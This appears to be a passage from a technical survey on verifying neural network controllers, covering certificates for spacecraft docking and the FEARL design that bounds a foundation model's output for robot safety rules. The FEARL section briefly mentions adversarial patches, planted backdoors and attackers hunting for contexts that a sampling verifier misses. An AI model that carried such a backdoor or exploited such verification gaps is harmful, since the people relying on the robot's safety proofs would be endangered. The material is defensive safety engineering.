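The car with the simpler controller in the previous section illustrates both. If its distance from the obstacle is $d$ and its speed is $v$, its next distance is $d - v$ and next speed is $d/4$. It starts 40 to 44 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second, so $2v \le d$. Whenever this condition holds, the next distance is at least $d/2$, which is positive. Twice the next speed is $d/2$, so the condition holds again. The car therefore never reaches the obstacle, and $d - 2v$ is a barrier function.

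The car also starts with $v \ge d/5$, and this condition still holds after each step because the next speed is $d/4$ and the distance shrinks. The distance therefore falls by at least 20% per second, so $d$ is a Lyapunov function on these states and the car comes within 1 metre of the obstacle in at most 17 seconds.

A *reach-while-avoid certificate* combines the two in one function $V$. Write $s$ for a state and $s'$ for the next state under the policy. For some numbers $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, the certificate must satisfy

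$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{start:}\quad & V(s) \le \beta && \text{for every starting state,}\\
\text{decrease:}\quad & V(s) - V(s') \ge \varepsilon && \text{for every undocked state with } V(s) \le \beta,\\
\text{separation:}\quad & V(s) \ge \alpha && \text{for every forbidden state.}
\end{aligned}
$$

A run starts with $V$ at most $\beta$. Until the craft docks, every step lowers $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$, so $V$ stays at most $\beta$ and the craft cannot be in a forbidden state, where $V$ is at least $\alpha$. If $V$ has a lowest value $V_{\min}$, it can't keep falling, so the craft must dock within $(\beta - V_{\min})/\varepsilon$ steps.

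This bound proves that the craft docks but is too large to be a useful deadline. Mandal and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, and their certificates equal −10 in the docking region. The bound is therefore at least 110 million steps, or about three and a half years with one-second steps. In simulation, policies of similar size took 50 to 59 steps on average.

The certificate is also a network, with two hidden layers of 30 ReLUs. Mandal and colleagues first train the policy with PPO, then train the policy and certificate together until no sampled state violates the inequalities. Marabou then searches for counterexamples, and they add points near each one to the training data and train again. They repeat this until Marabou finds none or 12 hours have passed. The joint training uses no reward, so the proof applies to a modified version of the policy that PPO produced.

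### Filtering

Without filtering, the network has to learn high values for forbidden states and low values for docked ones. Filtering adds a small program that returns 1.2 for any forbidden state and −10 for any docked state, and calls the network only for the rest. The separation condition then holds automatically, because 1.2 is greater than $\alpha$, which is 1.00001.

Fixing the value of docked states makes the decrease condition easier to learn. Otherwise, a network with random initial weights may give some docked states a value above $\beta$, and a step that docks would count as a violation. With filtering, Marabou has to verify that from every remaining state with $V \le \beta$, the next state is not forbidden and either $V$ falls by $\varepsilon$ or the craft docks.

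Mandal and colleagues compared the two versions in five runs for each size of starting square. The craft always starts at rest.

| Starting positions | Unfiltered runs with a proof | Filtered runs with a proof | Average time, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| within ±1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 h |
| within ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 h |
| within ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 h |
| within ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
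| within ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |

The averages include only successful runs. For the unfiltered version, the researchers wrote their own implementation of an earlier method, because the existing tool uses a slightly different definition and a different verifier.

### Composition

To cover larger starting squares, Mandal and colleagues chain several certificates, each with its own policy. The innermost policy takes the craft from a small square to the docking region. The next policy starts from a larger square and only has to bring the craft to a state where the inner certificate is at most $\beta$, because the inner policy is already proved to reach the docking region from there. A switching program selects the policy with the smallest starting square that contains the craft, then switches to the next policy inwards each time the craft reaches the current policy's goal. Every stage ends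 after finitely many steps, so the full run to the docking region is also finite.

An arriving craft is moving, so the outer policy's goal should include moving craft. The set where the inner certificate is at most $\beta$ does, but the inner starting square contains only craft at rest. Using this set as the goal means that the verifier has to include the inner certificate's network in its queries for the outer certificate. Accepting the regions of all earlier certificates as goals would make each stage easier for the craft but add another network to the queries at every stage.

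The chain that reached the largest square grew by 2 metres in each direction at a time:

| Starting positions | Certificates in the chain | Fastest total time | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| within ±3 m | 1 | 1.0 h | 1.8 h |
| within ±5 m | 2 | 1.8 h | 3.0 h |
| within ±7 m | 3 | 2.5 h | 2.8 h |
| within ±9 m | 4 | 3.6 h | 4.4 h |
| within ±11 m | 5 | 5.7 h | 7.7 h |

All five runs succeeded at every stage after the first. The times understate the total work because each stage builds on the fastest of five runs at the previous stage. Even the average in the last row is taken over runs that differ only in the final stage. The researchers chose the sizes of the squares by hand and leave a general rule for choosing them to future work.

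The largest square also covers less than 1% of the area in the original task, where the craft can start up to 150 metres away. Within the square, the orbital terms in the equations amount to less than 1% of the acceleration from one thruster at full power, so the proofs provide little evidence of how well the method handles orbital motion at longer range.

### Why the inequalities hold only on part of the box

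The decrease condition applies only where $V(s) \le \beta$, because requiring it everywhere would make a proof impossible. In the largest docking proof, the allowed positions extend to ±12 metres. Suppose the craft is at $x = 11.9$ and moving outwards at 0.2 metres per second, which is an allowed speed. It needs 0.24 metres to stop under full reverse thrust, so it leaves the allowed area whatever the policy does. This state belongs to the losing set, where no certificate can satisfy the conditions, so a verifier that checked the whole box would always find a violation.

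The states where $V$ is below some level $\rho$ form a *sublevel set*. When $V$ is a network, this set has an irregular shape, but alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets. Li and colleagues therefore enclose the sublevel set in a box $B$ and turn the condition "if $V(s) < \rho$, then the inequality holds" into a choice between two alternatives:

$$V(s) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \bigl(V(s') \le (1 - \kappa)V(s) \ \text{ and }\ s' \in B\bigr) \qquad \text{for every } s \in B.$$

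In their version, $V$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and $\kappa$ is the fraction by which $V$ must fall at each step. A run that starts in $B$ with $V$ below $\rho$ cannot satisfy the left-hand alternative, so the right-hand one must hold. The next state is then also in $B$ with $V$ below $\rho$, so the same argument applies at every later step. The requirement $s' \in B$ is necessary because the verifier has checked only states in $B$.

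For example, suppose that each step replaces a number $x$ with $x^3$, that $V(x) = |x|$ and that the box $B$ runs from −1.5 to 1.5. From 1.2 the next value is 1.728, which is further from zero and outside the box, so a check of the whole box fails. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the required decrease holds for $|x|$ up to about 0.95, and $V \ge \rho$ holds for $|x| \ge 0.9$, so every point in the box satisfies at least one of the two alternatives.

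Neither alternative holds throughout the piece from 0.8 to 1, so the verifier has to split it. If it splits at 0.9, the decrease holds on the inner half and $V \ge \rho$ on the outer half. Both alternatives hold between 0.9 and 0.95, and without this overlap the verifier might have to keep splitting near the boundary. Alpha-beta-CROWN bounds the alternatives together and discards a piece as soon as it proves either one throughout it. Marabou needs no such rewriting for the docking proof, because the user can add $V(s) \le \beta$ to the description of a counterexample.

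Li and colleagues treat barrier functions in the same way. If the safe states are those with $h(s) \ge 0$, then each state must either have $h(s) < 0$ or satisfy a limit on how fast $h$ may fall. For a *control barrier function*, it is enough that some allowed action meets this limit. If the motion depends linearly on the action, the verifier only has to check the extreme actions, which for the docking craft are the four combinations of full thrust. This check proves that a safe action exists, but it doesn't prove that the policy chooses one.

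### Other methods on the same spacecraft

In a companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried to prove docking without a learned certificate. Docking is a *liveness* property, which requires that something good eventually happens. They used *k-induction*, which links $k$ copies of the policy and the spacecraft's dynamics and checks what happens over $k$ steps from any state in a region. They tried to prove that after $k$ steps, either $|x| + |y|$ or $|\dot x| + |\dot y|$ has fallen by at least a fixed amount.

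The region covered positions within ±25 metres and velocities within ±0.2 metres per second on each axis. Marabou proved the property in all 71 subregions, for values of $k$ between 1 and 12. The median time was under 2 seconds and the longest was 72 minutes. Subregions near the docking area were the hardest.

The speed cannot fall for ever, so the property implies that the craft must eventually move closer, provided it stays within the ranges that Marabou checked. It does not imply that the craft will dock, because it could alternate for ever between being far away and slow and being near and fast. The researchers acknowledge this and leave a complete proof to future work. Such a proof would also need to show that once the craft starts moving closer, it ends up closer by a fixed amount.

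Even this partial result required a new policy. The original design, with two layers of 256 units, had counterexamples in many regions for every $k$ the researchers tried. In one counterexample, the craft starts about 0.7 metres from the origin, almost at rest, and moves steadily away before turning round. The researchers reduced the layers to 20 units, trained from starting distances of up to 5 metres and rewarded reductions in $|x| + |y|$. The craft flew much more directly under the new policy.

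Three reachability methods gave no guarantee:

- Working forwards from the starting states, the researchers could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the docking region.
- Working backwards from the docking region, it was difficult to compute large enough sets of earlier states.
- Dividing the states into cells produced loops, and every cell had a path that led out of the grid.

In one path through the cells, the craft approaches for three steps, then its computed velocity changes sign and it drifts out of the grid. A real run may never follow this path, because each step in the path can start from a different point in the cell than the previous step reached. The VerticalCAS proof also used cells, but it only had to show that the flight avoids the collision region for 40 seconds. A proof of docking has to rule out every loop, and here some loops remained even with smaller cells.

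### What a certificate costs

Like the braking proofs, the docking proof depends on the model of the motion. It guarantees a decrease of only $10^{-7}$ per step, so a weak thruster or a small sensor error could cancel that decrease. Li and colleagues give a condition that allows for disturbances. If a disturbance adds at most $\nu$ to $V$ at each step, and $V$ otherwise falls by a fraction $\kappa$, the system stays in the sublevel set as long as $\nu \le \kappa\rho$. The verifier then treats the disturbance as an extra input, and the certificate needs a larger margin.

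The equations of motion also have to be entered correctly. Both docking papers omit the time step from one term of the printed formula for the next position. With that formula, full thrust along $y$ would move the craft 162 metres along $x$ in a step of zero length. The researchers' code presumably has the correct formula, since the simulated craft docks, but if the code had the same error, a verifier would not detect it.

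A failed search for a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe, because a larger certificate network or a longer run might succeed. Training directly on the verifier's bounds can help. Li and colleagues report that, for a two-dimensional quadrotor, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

The number of boxes to check can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, which further limits the method. The docking state has four variables, whereas the state of a craft that moves and rotates in three dimensions has twelve.

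Later work on docking has pursued different goals. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the same equations of motion, but with a conventional linear controller and a learned correction. The paper proves a gain bound of 1.23, compared with 1.79 from a simpler method. A gain bound limits how strongly the system amplifies disturbances, so it does not show that the craft docks or obeys the speed limit. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) addresses docking with more state variables and uses networks to represent the set of states from which a craft can reach its goal safely. Like a learned certificate, the set is a proof only once a verifier has checked it.

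Other researchers are extending the certificates. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bounds to verify learned barrier functions, and *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) addresses systems of connected parts.

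## A bounded learned input in robots that use foundation models

The controllers in the previous sections are small networks whose input is a short list of numbers. A robot that follows instructions such as "go to the red circle" needs a much larger network. Engineers usually build one by adapting a *foundation model*, a network trained on a very large collection of text or images. *Vision-language-action models* are foundation models that take camera images and a written instruction as input and output robot movements. SmolVLA is a small one, but the version discussed below still has about 256 million weights, far too many for current verifiers.

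In June 2026, Corsi, Kim and Fox proposed FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), a design in which only a small part of such a controller has to be verified. The controller consists of two networks. The large one turns the images and the instruction into a *context vector* of 12 to 128 numbers. The small one, with two hidden layers of 32 units, chooses the action based on this vector and the readings of the robot's safety sensors. The safety rules involve only the sensor readings and the action, so the verifier can ignore the large network.

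### Why the context vector passes through tanh

Verification requires a bounded input set. The sensors have known ranges, but the output of a large network normally has no limits. FEARL applies tanh to each entry of the context vector, so a vector with $k$ entries always lies in the cube $[-1, 1]^k$. Limits based on the largest values recorded in testing would not give this guarantee, because an unusual image might produce larger ones. The small network starts after the tanh, so the verifier doesn't have to bound the tanh itself.

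Let $f$ be the small network, $R$ a region of sensor readings and $Y$ the forbidden actions in that region. The property is

$$f(s, z) \notin Y \quad \text{for every } s \in R \text{ and every } z \in [-1, 1]^k.$$

For example, suppose a robot has one distance reading $s$ in metres and one context value $z$, and drives forward when $4s + 0.5z - 1 \ge 0$. It must not drive forward when $s$ is at most 0.1. The tanh keeps $z$ at or below 1, so for these values of $s$ the left-hand side is at most $0.4 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.1$, and the rule holds for every context. Without the tanh, $z$ could be 3, and the robot would drive forward even at $s = 0$.

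### What it buys and what it costs

A proof for every context still holds if the large network misinterprets an image or instruction, or if engineers retrain it and leave the small network alone. It also covers deliberate attacks on the large network. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes two kinds: patches in the camera's view that disrupt the policy, and backdoors planted during training. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need several layers of safeguards because people can trick them into unsafe actions. In FEARL, a misleading image or instruction can affect the small network only through a context vector in the cube, so the robot may go to the wrong place but will still obey the rules.

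The drawback is that the verifier also has to check contexts that never occur. If the weight on $z$ in the example were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the rule would fail at $s = 0.1$ and $z = 1$. If the large network never output more than 0.5 near an obstacle, the robot would comply in practice, but the verifier would still report a counterexample. To pass, the small network has to weight the sensors heavily enough to outweigh the context wherever a rule applies.

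Each context entry also adds an input. FEARL uses an extended version of ε-ProVe, the sampling method from the section on robot navigation, whose guarantee weakens as inputs are added. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that ε-ProVe finds at least a fraction $((k-2)/k)^d$ of the safe volume, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $k$ here measures the width of the safe regions relative to the smallest box allowed. With $k = 10$, this minimum is 64% for two inputs but only 0.6% for 23. ε-ProVe often finds far more than the minimum, but *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) warns that it can produce so many fragments that it runs out of memory.

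An image generator can also give a verifier a bounded learned input, as in the emergency braking test with camera images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained one for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading errors plus two values between −1 and 1, and produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce. Real images may differ, so they also measured how close the generator comes to each training image. FEARL doesn't need this measurement because its cube contains every possible context. However, FEARL's properties concern single decisions and separate sensors, while the runway proof covers a whole run of a controller that depends on its camera to stay safe.

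### Three environments

Corsi, Kim and Fox tested FEARL in three simulated environments and used two different large networks in one of them. The last row of the table follows from the printed rules.

| | Playground | Indoor, custom | Indoor, SmolVLA | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety sensors | position: 2 values, 0 to 1 | lidar: 11 values, 0 to 3 m | same | position and heading: 3 values, 0 to 1 |
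| Context entries | 64 | 12 | 16 | 128 |
| Actions | right, left, up, down | turn left, turn right, forward | same | forward, backward, turn left, turn right |
| Share of sensor range where a rule applies | 36% | under 1% | under 1% | 25% |

In Playground, a disc moves around a square arena towards one of three coloured circles. When it is within 10% of an edge, it must not move towards that edge. Each move covers about 1% of the arena's width and the disc has no momentum, so obeying this rule at every decision keeps it inside. The losing set, which complicated the example of the vehicle in front of the wall, therefore adds no further restriction here. The rules do not cover the obstacles in the arena, although hitting one ends the run. The language and image networks were trained together with the small network, using PPO.

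The indoor robot is a Hello Robot Stretch 2 in a room 6 metres square. Five rules forbid it to drive forward when certain neighbouring lidar readings are all 0.2 metres or less, and four of these rules also forbid turning towards the obstacle. The robot moves at most 6.3 centimetres per decision, so it has about three decisions to react. In the custom version, the researchers first taught the language network to identify the target and the image network to report positions, then used PPO to train the small network on the resulting 12 numbers. In the other version, an adapter reduces SmolVLA's internal representation to 16 numbers, and the researchers used PPO to train the adapter, the small network and some added weights in SmolVLA together.

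The outdoor robot is a four-legged Unitree GO2 in an area 16 metres square. Within 2 metres of a boundary, it must not walk forward when facing the boundary or backward when facing away from it. For this robot, the researchers first trained a compact teacher policy on exact positions. The FEARL policy then controlled the robot while the teacher supplied the correct action for each state the robot visited.

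### Certified volume and performance

After verification, a shield checks the robot's actions wherever ε-ProVe has not certified the policy. ε-ProVe's certification is a statistical result, not a proof.

| | Playground | Indoor, custom | Indoor, SmolVLA | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified volume | 99.4% | 78.9% | 91.2% | 82.7% |
| Verification time | 23 s | 25 min | 45 min | 55 min |
| Violations, without and with shield | 0%; 0% | 1.3%; 0% | 2.7%; 0% | 1.6%; 0% |
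| Success, without and with shield | 100%; 100% | 73.1%; 71.3% | 80.1%; 68.2% | 89.6%; 87.2% |
| Actions replaced | 0.09% | 0.12% | 1.13% | 0.74% |

Certified volume did not always fall as the number of context entries rose. The SmolVLA version has four more entries than the custom version in the same room, but a larger share of its input set was certified.

Corsi, Kim and Fox say the shield causes minimal disruption. That fits three of the four cases, but with the SmolVLA policy, the shield lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points while preventing violations in 2.7% of episodes. This may be because the policy keeps choosing a move that the shield blocks, so the robot stays where it is until time runs out.

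The certified volumes are hard to interpret. Corsi, Kim and Fox define them as shares of the input domain, but no rule applies in most of that domain. Outdoors, any policy is safe in 75% of the sensor range. If 82.7% refers to the whole range, ε-ProVe certified only 7.7 of the remaining 25 percentage points, or 31% of the inputs where a policy could break a rule. If it refers only to the regions with rules, the result is much better. Indoors, any policy is safe in at least 99% of the range, so a figure of 78.9% for the whole range would mean that ε-ProVe left many boxes undecided where every policy is safe. This is possible, because it could make at most 20 successive cuts, and isolating readings below 0.2 metres takes about four cuts for each beam.

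It is also unclear how much the verification adds once there is a shield. A shield that ran at every step would prevent the same violations and also let safe actions through unchanged. Skipping the shield in certified regions saves computation, which matters for an elaborate shield like the one Corsi and colleagues built in 2024 from 1,000 logical formulas per task. FEARL's indoor rules need only a few comparisons between lidar readings and 0.2, which take almost no computation compared with running a network with 256 million weights.

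### How strong the statistical guarantee is

In the simulations, ε-ProVe tested 3,500 samples per box. The goal was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of each certified box was unsafe. If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, its chance of passing is at most $0.995^{3500}$, or about 1 in 42 million. The overall confidence is therefore at least 99.99% for up to about 4,200 certified boxes. Making 20 cuts could produce about a million certified boxes, which would lower the confidence to 97.5%.

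The 0.5% limit is a more serious weakness, because the property is supposed to hold for *every* context. In the custom indoor version, three of the 12 context entries identify the target. One of them is 1 and the other two are 0, and then the tanh turns the 1 into 0.76. Only 0.3% of the cube has all three entries within 0.1 of one of the three resulting patterns. If ε-ProVe samples contexts uniformly, a small network could choose a forbidden action for every context that the robot uses and still meet the 0.5% limit.

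A network with 64 hidden units is unlikely to behave that way by accident, but an attacker may search for such contexts, and a backdoor may respond only to a narrow range of them. A sound verifier would rule this out. In their 2024 shielding work, Corsi and colleagues used Marabou to recheck the apparently safe boxes in one of two tasks, but the FEARL results rely on ε-ProVe alone. A second check of those results looks feasible, at least for the indoor versions, since Marzari and colleagues used the verifier VeriNet to confirm one of ε-ProVe's results on a navigation network with 22 inputs and two layers of 64 units, twice as wide as FEARL's small network.

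### Three bounds that depend on where the robot goes

Corsi, Kim and Fox derive three bounds from the certified volume. All three contain a factor $\bar d$, which limits how unevenly the robot can visit inputs, as $M$ does in the section on robot navigation. When volumes are given as shares of the whole input set, $\bar d$ equals 1 if the robot visits all inputs equally often and is higher otherwise.

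- **Violations.** The share of steps on which the robot breaks a rule in a certified region is at most $\bar d$ times 0.5% of the certified volume, with the stated confidence.
- **Interventions.** The share of steps that the policy spends in uncertified regions, where the shield may intervene, is at most $\bar d$ times the uncertified volume.
- **Lost value.** The shield can reduce the expected total reward only by changing actions in uncertified regions. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total without the shield and $J(\bar\pi)$ the total with it,

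$$J(\pi) - J(\bar\pi) \;\le\; T \,\bar d\, \mu(U)\, R_{\max},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\mu(U)$ is the uncertified volume and $R_{\max}$ limits how much one changed action can cost.

Even with $\bar d = 1$, these bounds are weak. For the custom indoor policy, the first bound allows violations on 0.39% of steps, or about two in a full 500-step episode. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the third bound allows a loss of about 105, although the best and worst possible totals in this task differ by only about 6.

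The true $\bar d$ is probably far above 1. As in Particle World, the readings that can occur among fixed obstacles have zero volume if there is no sensor noise. The density then has no finite maximum, so the bounds give no limit. Sensor noise makes the maximum finite but still very large. The test results are therefore better evidence about these policies than the bounds are.

### A real robot and its sensors

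Corsi, Kim and Fox also ran a version of the indoor policy on a real Stretch 2 in an area of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the shield, the robot reached its target in 61.1% of 18 episodes and never collided. Without it, the success rate was the same, but the robot collided in 27.8% of episodes. At that rate, the chance of 18 episodes without a collision would be only 0.3%, so the shield almost certainly helped. But 18 episodes are too few to rule out a collision rate as high as 15% with the shield.

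The verification behind this test was weaker. It certified 77.1% of the input domain with 100 samples per box, and the researchers again give a limit of 0.5%, this time with 97.6% confidence. By ε-ProVe's formula, 100 samples give only 39% confidence in that limit for a single box, and reaching 97.6% would take about 744 samples.

In one failure, the tracking system reported the wrong position. The robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles, as designed, because the indoor rules depend only on lidar. The same error would undermine the outdoor rules, which use position as a safety input.

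The lidar readings also have to be right. If a glass door is 10 centimetres ahead but the lidar reads 3 metres, driving forward breaks none of FEARL's rules. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *GlassGuard* that laser beams may pass through glass, leaving a glass wall off the robot's map. Their method, which combines lidar with camera images, recovered 85% of the glass in nine building-scale scenes.

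The software that prepares the readings can also make an obstacle seem further away than it is. If a beam returns no valid reading, the software enters 3 metres, the value for open space. It also averages the last three to five scans, taken about a tenth of a second apart. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 metres per second, averaging five scans makes an obstacle straight ahead seem 5 centimetres further away, a quarter of the 0.2-metre limit.

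### Dangers that the rules leave out

The rules miss some dangers even when every sensor works. As printed, the indoor rule for obstacles straight ahead applies only if all three central beams are short. At 0.2 metres, a flat obstacle has to be about 13 centimetres wide to block all three, so a chair leg would not trigger the rule. Outdoors, the rules apply only when the robot is within 45 degrees of facing directly towards or away from a boundary. They still allow a robot 20 centimetres from the boundary to walk forward if it is heading towards the boundary at 60 degrees from the direct line. If the forward command means 1 metre per second, the next half-second step moves the robot 25 centimetres towards the boundary and out of the permitted area.

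The indoor rules can also forbid every action the robot has. If there are obstacles within 0.2 metres on both sides, the robot may not turn left, turn right or drive forward, and it has no reverse action. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by checking before deployment that at least one action satisfies all the rules for every possible observation. The five indoor rules would fail that check unless the robot gained another action, such as stopping.

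Many requirements can't be stated in terms of lidar readings or positions. The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes physical safety from two other requirements, choosing actions that suit the situation and respecting human intentions and norms. FEARL's rules cover only part of physical safety. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate rules from ordinary language into formal logic. This allows a wider range of rules, but the translation can be wrong.

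Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example of a rule against placing a glass cup near the edge of a table. An engineer could add an object detector's output to the safety inputs and verify the small network against this rule. But the proof would depend on the detector recognising the cup, and failing to recognise it is the kind of error in a large network that FEARL is designed to make harmless.
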